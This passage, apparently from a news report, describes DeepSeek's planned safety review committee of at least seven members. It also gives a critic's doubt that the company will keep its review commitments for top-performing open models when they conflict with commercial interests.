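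The committee will have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep promises like these when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy makes such a conflict likely, because it requires the most review for models that beat every other open model, which are the ones DeepSeek would gain most by publishing quickly.
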